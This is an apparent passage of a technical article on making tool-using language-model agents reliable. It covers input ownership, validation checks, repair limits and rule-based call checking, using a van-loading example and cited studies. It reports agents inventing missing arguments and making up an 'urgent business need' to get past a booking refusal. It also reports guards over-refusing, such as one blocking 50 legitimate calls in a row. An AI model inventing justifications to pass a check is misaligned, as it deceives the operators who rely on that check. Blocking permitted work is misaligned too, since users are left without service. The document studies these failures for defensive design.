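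Sharing the conversion between model and code is also risky. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values from published graphs, one of which plotted the square of the required quantity. Sometimes the model and the code both took the square root and sometimes neither did, and either way the result was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The developers then required the model to return the plotted values and identify the quantity, and left the conversion to the code, which reduced the error to about 10%. In the van problem, a double conversion would turn 1,000 pounds into 454 and then into 206 kg, and the solver would recommend an empty van, which is the right answer for that incorrect input.

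### How models fill in arguments

The case for restricting the model's role depends on how often the model supplies a wrong value. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus, all of which are now old. They used 600 runs from each model as the answer key, then repeated the runs with 15 alterations to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the output of earlier tools.

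With the first or last value deleted from the request, 42% to 59% of runs passed a tool some value that departed from the task. The deletion doesn't account for all of these, since changing the naming style of fields in a tool's output, which removes no information, gave rates of 1% to 20%. Subtracting each model's rate under that harmless change leaves an effect of roughly 31 to 54 percentage points. Invented argument names, which a schema check would catch, appeared in fewer than 4% of runs under every alteration.

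The experiment used single-turn requests, so the models could not ask and wait for an answer. Some runs still succeeded despite the deletion. A request that lost the language code "ja" still mentioned Japanese, and in other runs the model found a tool that could look up the missing value.

Models also choose wrong values when nobody has removed anything. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite write realistic requests for seven sets of tools, along with the calls that should satisfy them. A second model graded the 391 resulting records and rated the choice of tools fully correct in 77% of them, but the arguments fully correct in only 42% and partly correct in another 57%. Inaccurate values were the main fault in 223 records, about five times as many as the next most common fault. Grading by a model from a different developer showed the same pattern.

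Scores were somewhat lower for tools with more arguments and a larger share of optional ones. The tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, averaged 11 arguments, and an argument named `ref` appeared in seven of them with different meanings. Gemini was writing test material rather than serving users, so 42% is not an estimate of how live agents perform. The result is still a reason to give a model fewer arguments to fill by taking capacity, weights and worth from records instead.

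*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested how models handle missing values, using 174 requests to biomedical tools, each of which omitted a value the tool required. Nine open-weight models, each run with reasoning on and off, invented the missing value in up to 62% of requests. The model and reasoning setting with the highest accuracy on the main benchmark invented it in 28%. Turning reasoning on made eight of the nine models invent values less often, although two of those eight also made far fewer calls overall.

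Tzanis and Klontzas also report that no setting handled more than 5.7% of these requests correctly, but they counted a response as correct only if the model called the right tool and left the missing argument empty. A model that replied with a sensible question got no credit, so the rate at which models invented the argument is a more useful figure.

Their own agents cannot invent a value because code collects the candidate values from the request and the schema, and a model only picks one of them or "not specified". If a required value is missing, the agent shows the user a fixed prompt. Six agents built this way identified the missing argument and handled the rest of the call correctly in 86% to 94% of the 174 requests. In two to six cases each, they filled in the missing argument with a value that belonged elsewhere in the request. For example, a loading agent might use order number 1,000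 as the capacity.

Stronger models are better at this but still not dependable. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 was the most robust model on unsolvable tasks, but models in general handled explicit conflicts far better than missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that carried on even though its instruction was missing a value and was grammatically incomplete without it. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.7 did not consistently stop on unclear instructions or proceed on clear ones.

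AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, provides indirect evidence for newer models. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guessed instead of declining when it could not answer correctly. The lowest rates on the firm's list are 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, but does not have one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

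These rates show that the most knowledgeable model does not necessarily guess the least. They do not carry over to tool arguments, because a model that guesses at an obscure fact might still ask about a van's capacity. A builder who switches to a more capable model should therefore test again whether it leaves missing values blank.

### Asking, using a default or letting the model guess

When the owner has no value, asking is worthwhile if a wrong value would do enough harm. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) calculates when to ask for an agent that builds block structures from incomplete instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. If a guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns 20*p* − 10 on average. Asking earns 5 if the answer leads to a correct structure, so guessing is better only when *p*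 is above 0.75. The agent's rule for guessing a missing number of blocks, which is to copy a neighboring stack or assume three, was right about 65% of the time, so the agent asks.

More generally, let *q* be the cost of a question and *L* the loss from a wrong value. Guessing pays when (1 − *p*) × *L* < *q*, or

*p* > 1 − *q*/*L*.

If a wrong load carries a penalty of 200 and interrupting the dispatcher carries a penalty of 2, guessing the unit is better than asking only if the guess is more than 99% likely to be right.

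A recorded default is also a guess, but a person makes it once, in advance, where others can review it. Defaults suit inputs whose usual value is well known and whose errors do little harm or are easy to notice. "No pallet has to travel" is a reasonable default if the dispatcher is shown it in the answer. A bad default causes the same error every time, so it does more damage than an occasional bad guess but is easier to trace.

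Letting the model guess makes sense only when someone will see the value before it takes effect. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where a user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The model assumed Apple and added it. When the user named Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list.

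Models tend not to ask for missing information on their own. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave incomplete requests to research agents, including GPT-5.4 with tools. Most often the agents didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each asked the right question for two thirds of the ambiguities about units, which were among the easier kinds. The harness should therefore ask for the unit whenever that field is empty, whether or not the model has noticed.

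Letting an agent ask the user questions doesn't always help either. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents question a user. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and solved 91% within three attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Is that 1,000 kg or 1,000 lb?" settles the unit, but a user could answer yes to "Is the capacity 1,000?" and leave the unit unknown.

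### When two sources disagree

Naming an owner for an input settles which value takes priority, but the harness should not always discard the other value silently. Suppose the register lists 1,000 kg and the dispatcher writes 900 kg. The dispatcher may know about a 100 kg tool rack that nobody entered in the register. The harness should hold the run, show both figures and prompt for a choice. If nobody answers in time, it can use 900 kg, because a load within that limit is safe under either figure. The best load is then worth 39 instead of 48, a loss worth accepting to avoid overloading the van. A difference of a kilogram or two is probably rounding, so the table should also set a tolerance.

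A trusted record helps only if it is the right one. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as canceling a flight reservation, when two records fitted the user's description. When the search returned one reservation but reported that two matched, 36 earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs. When it listed both reservations, they went ahead in 20%. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, so that the agent could not tell there was a second to ask about, these three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

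Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only when each assumption behind the action has been confirmed by what the agent has seen, settled by the user's answer, or disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. Instructing agents in the prompt to do only what the user's words authorized cut the 54% to 9%, but it was a poor substitute for a better search tool because it also made agents act less often when there was only one record and nothing to doubt.

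Changing the lookup worked better. In a simulated shop, two customers shared a name and zip code. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents altered that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Another lookup required a street address and returned no account until the address matched. If the user was truthful and knew the address, this lookup ruled out these errors, and the earlier agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. A fleet register could do the same. If "the white van" matches two vehicles, the register should return an error saying that the license plate is required.

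### Defaults that nobody chose

An ownership table omits any input its builder doesn't know about. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in JutulGPT, an agent that uses GPT-5.2 to set up a simulator of fluid flow through underground rock. When a choice is left open, JutulGPT either asks the user or picks a value and logs it as an assumption.

In one test, a user asked for a model of water pushing oil through three layers of rock over ten years, and told the agent to consult on important decisions and state all its assumptions. Before writing any code, the agent asked about the rock's porosity, the fluid properties, the starting conditions and the wells, and proposed a default for each with a short justification. The user accepted many of the defaults but replaced the constant porosity with one that varied from place to place.

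Lie and colleagues then had the agent describe the finished model in three texts of decreasing detail, and had a fresh agent rebuild the model from each text. All three rebuilt models ran successfully, but they did not match the original. The one based on the technical report treated the fluids as incompressible, so the water sank quickly beneath the oil. In the original, the fluids were compressible and mixed much more.

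The report left out compressibility because the first agent made no explicit choice about it. The agent's code called a function that assumed a compressible fluid by default, and, as Lie and colleagues point out, an assumption log can't include a choice that was never made.

They suggest a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to the simulator's defaults, with each item either logged or confirmed by the user. Code can produce much of that list by reading the solver's full settings once the problem has loaded, rather than relying on the model to list them. The van tool also assumes one trip and enough floor space for any load within the weight limit, though nobody entered either condition.

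People leave the same gaps. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison in which 18 teams simulated underground carbon storage from the same unusually detailed description. Unreported set-up choices affected the results at least as much as documented ones.

### What to record about each value

A provenance record states where a value came from and why the system used it. The harness should write one for every input, including defaults. For the van's capacity it might look like this:

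```
{"input": "capacity",
 "value": 1000,
 "unit": "kg",
 "source": "fleet register, van 7, field max_load",
 "reason": "register owns capacity; message said 1,000, no unit",
 "time": "2026-12-04T07:42:10Z"}
```

The recorded source of each input should be specific enough for someone else to find the value again. *SAP* (2026), which generates training examples of tool use, labels each argument as coming from the initial state, an earlier tool's output, an earlier user message, the model itself or a substitute for an unavailable source. The label also gives the turn and field if the argument came from an earlier output. A builder can use similar categories and then search the logs for every binding input that the model made up.

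The reason matters because a correct value can look wrong without it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) examines models that judge whether an argument is correct. In one case the right alarm time was 17:00 and a real model had entered 15:00. Without an explanation of where the value came from, one of four judges accepted only the wrong time and two accepted both. With a correct explanation, all four accepted 17:00 and rejected 15:00. The risk, as the paper's title suggests, is that a reviewer who follows the stated reason will also follow a mistaken one.

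The time shows which version of a record the system read. If the solver plans a load of 1,000 kg at 7:42 and the garage fits a tool rack at noon, lowering the limit in the register to 900 kg, the load was still correct when the solver chose it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends also linking each value to the tool's output and to whatever later used that output. If the register turns out to be wrong, the company can then find every load that depended on it.

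The harness should fill in the source and time for each value itself, from the lookup it performed. A model asked to write the record afterward could invent the source, just as it could invent the value.

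## Checking a suggested input before the solver runs

Suppose the tool `best_load` still takes the capacity as an argument, and the model fills in 1,100 kg for a van that can carry 1,000 kg. The value is a number, as required, and it is plausible because the company's vans carry between 500 and 1,500 kg. The solver returns A and B, which weigh exactly 1,100 kg and are worth 54, though A and C would do equally well. A program that compares the total weight with the stated capacity also uses 1,100 kg, so it reports no error and the van leaves 100 kg overweight.

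Three kinds of check can run before the solver does. A schema check tests whether an input has the required fields, types and format. An admissibility check tests whether the values are possible and consistent with one another. A fidelity check tests whether the inputs match what the user asked for. The suggested value of 1,100 kg passes the schema and admissibility checks. But the dispatcher asked for a load for van 7, which the fleet register lists at 1,000 kg. Only a fidelity check that compares the two figures finds the error.

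The checks should run in that order because a program can't test whether "about a ton" lies between 500 and 1,500, and it can't look up the capacity of a van that the call doesn't name.

### What each check can catch

The schema validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, checks that each call includes every required field and no undeclared ones. It also checks the type of each value and enforces numeric limits, lists of permitted values, and the length and pattern of text. When a call fails, the model gets an error message identifying the failure.

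Declaring that an input must be a number or true-or-false stops a model from filling it with a placeholder string. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of how to repair tool documentation, found a placeholder string in 721 of the 3,577 text values that two models supplied, but in none of the 1,897 values that had to be numbers or true-or-false. However, a model that can't write a placeholder in a number field may invent a number instead. A better schema lets the model mark a value as unknown, and the harness then gets the value from its owner.

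A schema check can enforce only what the schema declares. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model labeled the parts of arguments in 112 texts. It never broke the rules for fields with a declared list of permitted values. Another field accepted any text and came with only an informal instruction to use a standard classification. The model filled it in wrongly in 24 of the 112 graphs, and neither the validator nor the reviewer could detect this because neither had a list to compare against. *SilentProbe* (2026) found that all 88 calls failed without an error when a tool's description gave only part of the permitted vocabulary, while none of 89 failed this way once the schema contained the full list.

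Even a complete schema misses most faults. *tok* (2026) planted 1,411 faults in diagrams of business processes. The schema check alone found 22.7% of them, mostly duplicate identifiers. Adding rules about how the parts of a diagram must fit together raised this to 85.8%. Tool calls show a similar pattern. In the records that Karumuri and colleagues graded, the main fault was an inaccurate value more than twice as often as it was a problem with format, type, completeness or naming.

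Admissibility checks cover individual values and the relations between them. For the van, every weight must be positive, no pallet may appear twice, and all compulsory pallets must fit together. If the call marks both A and B as compulsory but their combined weight exceeds the van's 1,000 kg limit, each value is valid on its own but no load can include both pallets. The solver would also detect this, but a check can identify the two pallets in conflict.

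A consistency check can catch an error only if it has other information to compare the input with. *CYGNET* (2026) describes a checker for database queries that caught every name missing from the database's schema. A harder test replaced a correct name with another valid one. The checker caught every swap when the query labeled the items at both ends of a relationship, because it could test whether the relationship connected items of those kinds, but it caught none when one end had no label. A consistency check would likewise miss the 1,100 kg, because nothing else in the call contradicts it.

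A fidelity check can make the missing comparison, provided the model did not write both values. If the model reads the dispatcher's message, notes a "requested capacity" of 1,100 kg and copies that into `capacity_kg`, comparing the two values only tests whether it copied correctly. The harness should fetch the register's figure itself. If the dispatcher's message also contains 1,100, the harness holds the run and asks for clarification, as it does for any conflict between the dispatcher and the register. If the figure came only from the model, the harness can use the register's 1,000 kg and log the difference. The solver then returns B and C, worth 48.

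A capacity can match the register and still be wrong, because the model may have named the wrong van. If the model writes "van 8" with a capacity of 1,100 kg, and the register lists the same capacity for van 8, the figures agree even if a different van will make the trip. This is another reason to leave the choice of van to the dispatcher.

### Reject, ask again, convert, limit or stop

When a check fails, the harness can respond in five ways. Suppose the model suggests 1,800 kg, which is above the 1,500 kg limit for any van in the fleet.

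| Response | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The solver does not run | The dispatcher gets no load |
| Ask the model again | The model proposes another capacity | It may pick any value that passes |
| Convert the type | None here, but text such as "1000" becomes a number | The conversion may change the value |
| Move to the nearest limit | The solver runs with 1,500 kg | The van is overloaded |
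| Stop for a person | The dispatcher supplies or confirms the capacity | Delay, and needless interruptions |

Asking the model again works well for mistakes of form. In *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025), models answer science questions using simulators of climate, influenza and city traffic. The harness discards any call that is not valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), uses field names that differ from the simulator's handbook, or contains a value outside the permitted range. It then prompts the model again until a call passes.

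Across 600 GPT-4o calls, the harness needed 30 retries (5%): 17 for climate, nine for influenza and four for traffic. Wrong field names caused 23 of the retries, invalid values four and malformed JSON three. A model can easily correct a wrong field name by rereading the tool's documentation, but this won't help it correct a wrong capacity, because the documentation doesn't state how much van 7 can carry.

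The 5% figure also leaves out valid calls that describe the wrong scenario. A climate simulation for the wrong city would pass all three tests. A later prompt tells the model to assume that the simulator's output is "100% correct and accurate" when revising its claims, so the model could then replace a true claim with a false one. Such cases may have been rare. Xu and colleagues found about 165 explicit errors among roughly 21,000 claims, and they trace only about 5% of those errors to a failure to turn a vague question into precise inputs.

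The published loop has no limit on attempts, and a live system needs one. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a simple limit. The agent may resubmit a flagged call if it still considers the call correct, but after a second flag the feedback directs it to the user.

The wording of the error message also matters. "Capacity must be between 500 and 1,500" could easily lead the model to answer 1,500. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, saw this kind of behavior in a travel-booking test. When the booking tool refused business class with a message that it required an urgent business need, agents often made one up and tried again. A safer message for the van would be "capacity must come from the register entry for this van", which shows the model where to look without revealing which numbers will pass.

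Converting an input's type is often harmless, but it can silently produce a wrong result. Turning the text "1000" into the number 1000 loses nothing, but JavaScript's standard function `parseInt` turns "1,000" into 1, so the solver would treat the van's capacity as 1 kg and leave the van empty. Databases also convert types silently. *Play by the Type Rules* (2025), a paper on using model answers in database queries, points out that the database program SQLite converts the text "40" to a number but cannot convert "The answer is 40." SQLite ranks any text above any number, so a query that checks whether that answer is greater than someone's age returns true for every age, with no error.

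A reasonable rule is to convert an input only when it has one possible reading, and to confirm the conversion by reversing it and comparing the result with the original. Anything else should count as a failed check. Unit conversions should stay in ordinary code. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) instead has a model convert types, match permitted values and change units. That is convenient, but *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) changed tools' interfaces in four ways and found that changes of unit were the hardest for models to follow.

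Moving a value to the nearest limit is worse, because it always changes the value. Let *V*(*c*) be the worth of the best load for a van with capacity *c*. For these four pallets,

*V*(1,000) = 48, *V*(1,100) = 54, *V*(1,500) = 69.

Silent adjustment is tolerable only for a hint. If the harness quietly changes the van's capacity from 1,800 kg to 1,500 kg, the solver correctly proves that the best load is worth 69 (A, B and D, for instance), but it has used the wrong capacity, and the real van leaves 500 kg overweight. The adjustment also hides the error, because 1,800 kg was an obvious sign that something had gone wrong, whereas 1,500 kg passes every later range check and looks ordinary in the log.

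### Eighty attempts to set up a simulation

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), from Stanford, reports the fullest test of these checks. It describes an agent that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage from a description in ordinary language. The simulator, GEOS, computes how fluids move through rock and how the rock deforms. It reads each problem from a structured text file called a deck, whose schema has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes.

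The agent divides the work as follows:

- The model interprets the request, extracts the requested parameters, writes the parts of the deck that no fixed rule covers, and proposes repairs when a run fails.
- Ordinary code converts units, calculates starting conditions and well controls, corrects links between parts of the deck, and runs the checks.
- GEOS solves the equations.
- Experts write the construction rules and acceptance criteria, and take over when the agent cannot resolve a problem.

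The agent accepts a simulation only if it runs to the end, passes every physics check that applies, and matches the request in both its inputs and its results. The agent treats missing data as a failure.

The main experiment used two problems: a plume of carbon dioxide rising through rock, and a pair of wells, one injecting and one extracting. Four versions of the agent attempted each problem ten times, for a total of 80 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote every deck, and the researchers turned repairs off.

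| Version of the agent | Passed the schema check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model without documentation | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + documentation, example decks and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + code that corrects the deck's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + code that calculates initial states and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model wrote valid input decks every time, but they described the wrong physical situation. Even with structural corrections, all ten plume attempts failed to reproduce the requested starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten well attempts broke the required relation between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the simulation began.

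The requests did not list these pressures, because they follow from the weight of the salt water above each point. At depth *d* the pressure is

*p*(*d*) = *p*₀ + *g* ∫₀ᵈ *ρ*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p*₀ is the pressure at the top, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ρ* is the density of the water. With a constant density of 1,000 kg per cubic meter, the pressure 5 km down would be about 49 million pascals. But the request called for the density given by the simulator's own fluid model, and a model writing a deck can only estimate the result. Code can calculate it. The well controls then follow from the pressure in the rock, so an error in one spreads to the other.

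The structural corrections were useful, although they look useless in the table. Taverniers and colleagues ran 20 saved decks with the new calculations, once with the structural corrections and once without. The agent accepted all 20 simulations with the corrections and nine without. All 11 failed runs stopped before the first step of the requested simulation. In nine of them, the deck lacked a regional pressure calculation that the code needed to set the wells.

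### The wrong injection rate

An error during development shows why the physics checks could not replace the fidelity checks. A request specified injecting 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The model's input decks used 5 or 10 kg per second and kept injecting after day 1,460. The simulations ran and passed a mass-balance check, because that check compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected.

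That check can't detect a wrong rate. If the deck injects at rate *r* for time *t*, the stored mass will rise by *r* × *t* in any simulation that loses no mass, whatever *r* and *t* are. The request implied injecting 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, which stores 2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg. Injecting 10 kg per second until day 3,650 would store 12.5 times as much and would also pass the check. The van example has the same problem when a program compares a load of 1,100 kg with a stated capacity of 1,100 kg.

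To fix this, Taverniers and colleagues use code to build the injection schedule from the requested values. Fidelity checks then compare the rate and dates in the deck with the request, and the stored mass with 252,288,000 kg, allowing a difference of 1%. Five complete runs passed. The model still extracts the requested values, so a misreading could affect the schedule and possibly the check.

In another test, the researchers planted seven faults in a valid deck, one at a time, and skipped all the checks that normally run before the simulator. Four faults stopped the simulator, a fifth failed the physics checks afterward, and two went undetected. One of these two was a negative density for solid rock, which is physically impossible, but the later density check covered only the fluid. An admissibility check on the input catches this fault. The other gave the sealing layer above the reservoir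 the permeability of the storage rock, so it no longer worked as a seal. Rock can have that permeability, so only a comparison with the requested layers reveals that the value is in the wrong place.

A fidelity check can also be too loose to do this. One of the study's permeability checks passes if at least one value in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. It is meant to catch copying and unit errors, and Taverniers and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't verify each region. A check that loose on the van's capacity would accept anything from about 83 kg to 12,000 kg.

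### Limits on repairs

Asking a model to fix a rejected input gives it another chance to change the problem. During development, the agent once regenerated a whole input deck to remove some warnings about scheduled events. The warnings disappeared, but the agent had also removed the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without simulating anything.

When repairing a supplied input deck, the model must now identify exactly which attribute or element to change. Code applies the edit to a copy, checks the schema and physical constraints, and confirms that required content is still there. If the edit fails, the original is unchanged. The agent does not repeat an edit for the same failure. It may make at most 20 attempts in general, and two after a failed physics or fidelity check, before it withholds the result or sends the case to a person. If a requested value is inadmissible, the agent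 does not silently replace it with an admissible one.

The researchers tested repair by breaking three valid decks in known ways, and in each case one local edit restored an acceptable simulation. They chose faults the program already had repair paths for, so the result doesn't show how often repair works on faults nobody anticipated.

They also tested a model as an extra critic on 12 valid inputs and 12 matching inputs that each contradicted the request in a way the coded checks did not cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions but approved only one valid input and sent the other 11 to a person. If 2% of inputs were wrong, a critic like that would send about 92 of every 100 inputs for review. The researchers had decided in advance that the critic must approve at least 11 of the valid inputs, and they left it out of the main system.

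The jump from 0 to 20 accepted simulations comes from two problems that the researchers had used while developing the code, and they held none back for a final test. All the decks came from one model, and a more capable one might calculate some of the pressures correctly on its own. A smaller trial with OpenFOAM, another simulator, gave more modest results for two fluid-flow cases. Without example files, adding code that builds parts of the input raised the success rate from 10% to 50% in one case and from 10% to 60% in the other. The study is good evidence that valid syntax is a poor sign of correctness, but weaker evidence of how often a similar agent would succeed on a new problem.

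### Checking the order of calls

Some inputs are acceptable only after the agent has completed another step. For example, a capacity of 1,000 kg is a safe input if the agent has just read it from the register, but otherwise it is a guess. MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, checks the order and arguments of an agent's calls. A model translates a written manual into formal rules once, and a program then applies the rules to every proposed call.

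Their running example is a manual for business travel. One rule requires a distance check before any booking, which they write for a route from *x* to *y* as

¬booked(*x*, *y*) **W** checked(*x*, *y*).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and **W** means "until, or forever if that never happens". The distance check must be for the same route as the booking, so a check from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Another rule restricts the class argument to "business" only if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. When an agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the same booking in economy. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding, up to a preset number of calls.

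The same kind of rule would catch the 1,100 kg. The agent must look up van 7 before it calls `best_load` for van 7, and the capacity in the call must equal the result of that lookup.

Agents sometimes ignore what they have just looked up. In a patient-registration task, they had to look up details such as insurance status and pass the results to a registration tool. Among runs the benchmark counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that disagreed with the lookups. The benchmark missed these mismatches because its scorer did not check the arguments passed to the tool, and its mock registration tool returned the right answer whatever the agent entered. With MENTOR's rule in place, none of the successful runs contained a mismatch.

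Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task, using four sets of tasks. MENTOR raised this rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77% on the easiest set and from 34% to 61% on an airline set. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points. The suggestions seem to matter as much as the refusals. A rival system that blocked business-class requests without proposing an alternative left the agent with no flight in 5 of 20 runs.

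A small part of the checking still depends on a model, which turns the request and any free-text results into labels that the rules can use. With GPT-4.1, this cost a modest 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task. Agents also made more calls. On a retail set, Gemma 4 went from 2.6 proposed calls per task to 5.2, although some of the extra calls were required steps it had previously skipped.

False refusals are harder to assess, because Anand and colleagues don't report a rate for MENTOR. They do describe a bad case in another system, DynaGuard, which uses a model to judge each call. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, by wrongly treating them as needing the user's confirmation first.

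MENTOR's results suggest, indirectly, that correct rules can do more harm than good when they are applied to wrong facts. On one set of tasks, Qwen3 with no checks succeeded in all five attempts 33% of the time. When weaker models did the labeling for MENTOR, it succeeded in all three attempts only 2% to 7% of the time, even though three out of three is easier to achieve than five out of five.

### What rules cost and what they miss

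Somebody has to write the rules, and they will never cover everything. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes work at CLEARSY, a French company that validates data for railway signaling. The team identified 147 rules in four of the European train control specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the available track data, and the team had written 22 of those. The other 104 depend on things like how equipment on the train behaves. The team had also written 60 rules of its own to keep the data consistent.

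An incomplete set of rules is most dangerous when people mistake a missing result for a pass. CLEARSY's solver therefore has a third verdict, "NONE", for a rule that found no relevant data. In a test of 42 rules on a track layout with planted errors, 28 rules passed, seven found errors and seven returned "NONE". Similarly, if the register has no entry for van 7, a van system should record that the capacity check never ran, not that it passed.

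Builders also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks for an airline customer-service test. If a check crashed, the harness let the call through, so a bug in the check wouldn't block a good call. Taverniers and colleagues instead withheld acceptance when a check broke down. Withholding acceptance is better for the van because a wrong load could be dangerous.

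A few rules can still raise an agent's success rate considerably. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed in GPT-4o-mini left the database in a wrong state without an error message. They added four checks that compared each proposed change with the current records, which raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2 improved by a similar amount, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that experiment only once. Nearly all the benefit for GPT-4o-mini came from the check on whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. That check was right all 161 times it refused a call, while another was right only 5% of the time.

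Having a model write the rules saves labor but introduces new mistakes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to turn written policies into rules, then tests the rules with ordinary code. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything, which blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Another required the user's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake. With the finished rules, the share of the airline agent's changes that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number of changes that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, so the rules do not seem to have blocked much legitimate work overall.

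Yu and colleagues use an easy test for false refusals. They replay the rules over records of past tasks that went well. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs. The test works only if the records resemble real use. The query checker in *CYGNET* refused none of its developers' own valid queries, but flagged 39 of the 683 valid queries (5.7%) that other people had written.

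Even a rate that low adds up when most inputs are correct. Let *b* be the share of inputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong inputs that a check refuses, and *f* the share of correct inputs that it also refuses. The share of refusals that are justified is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 2% of inputs are wrong and a check refuses all of them, but also refuses 5.7% of the correct ones, only about 26% of its refusals are justified. A dispatcher who sees about three false alarms for every real one will soon start ignoring them. A builder can run a new rule silently for a few weeks, recording what it would have refused, and enforce it only once most of those refusals prove correct.

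The objection to writing rules is weakest for values that recur and have a reliable record. Checking the van's capacity against the register takes one lookup and one line of code, and that line works for every van and load.

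## Letting a model guide a solver's search without changing its answer

A hint needs less checking than a capacity, because a wrong hint should only slow the search. This is true only if the solver uses the suggestion as a hint, and many solvers also accept suggestions in forms that can change the load they return.

Some advice adds statements to the problem, such as "A must travel", and whether that is safe is purely a question of logic. Other advice, such as a starting load or a choice of settings, changes only how the solver works through the problem. Whether this second kind is safe depends mostly on when the solver stops.

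### When a result carries over to the original problem

Let F be a yes-or-no version of the van problem: is there a load of whole pallets that weighs at most 1,000 kg and is worth at least a given target? Let G be the problem the solver receives after the harness applies the model's advice.

If G follows from F, every load that satisfies F also satisfies G, so a proof that no load satisfies G also proves that no load satisfies F. For example, F might require whole pallets while G lets the warehouse split them. The best split load is worth 49.2, so no load of whole pallets can reach a target of 50. A solution to G does not prove that F has one, because a split load worth 49 exists but no load of whole pallets is worth 49.

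If G is F with an extra condition, every load that satisfies G also satisfies F, but a proof that no load satisfies G does not show that none satisfies F. When the extra condition is "A must travel" and the target is 45, the solver finds A and D, which is also a valid load for the original problem. With a target of 46, it correctly proves that no load containing A meets the target, but B and C still solve the original problem.

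| What the solver receives | It finds a load | It proves there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker problem that follows from F | F may still have none | F has none |
| F with a condition that narrows it | The load satisfies F | F may still have one |
| F with a condition that already follows from it | The load satisfies F | F has none |

The constraint "A and B cannot travel together" belongs in the last row because their weights already prevent them from travelling together. Adding it may save the solver some work without excluding any otherwise valid load.

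When a narrowed problem has no solution, the harness can check whether the added condition caused this by having the solver search for a solution to the original problem, F, that breaks the condition. Any such solution solves the original problem. If none exists, the condition follows from F, so F has no solution either. With a target of 46, the solver searches for loads without A and finds B and C. With a target of 49, it finds no load with or without A, so no load is worth 49.

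The same reasoning applies when the solver looks for the best load. Forcing A gives a load worth 45, which the solver labels optimal. This proves only that the best load for the original problem is worth at least 45. The harness should either relabel the result as a valid load or run the solver again on the original problem with a target of 46.

### LinguaArray, where every accepted hint is safe

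*Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents LinguaArray, a system built on these two proofs. It pairs a language model with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays or other data can be true. Programmers use such solvers to look for bugs, often representing a computer's memory as arrays. The solver returns "sat" if the formula can be true and "unsat" if it can't, but sometimes stops without an answer.

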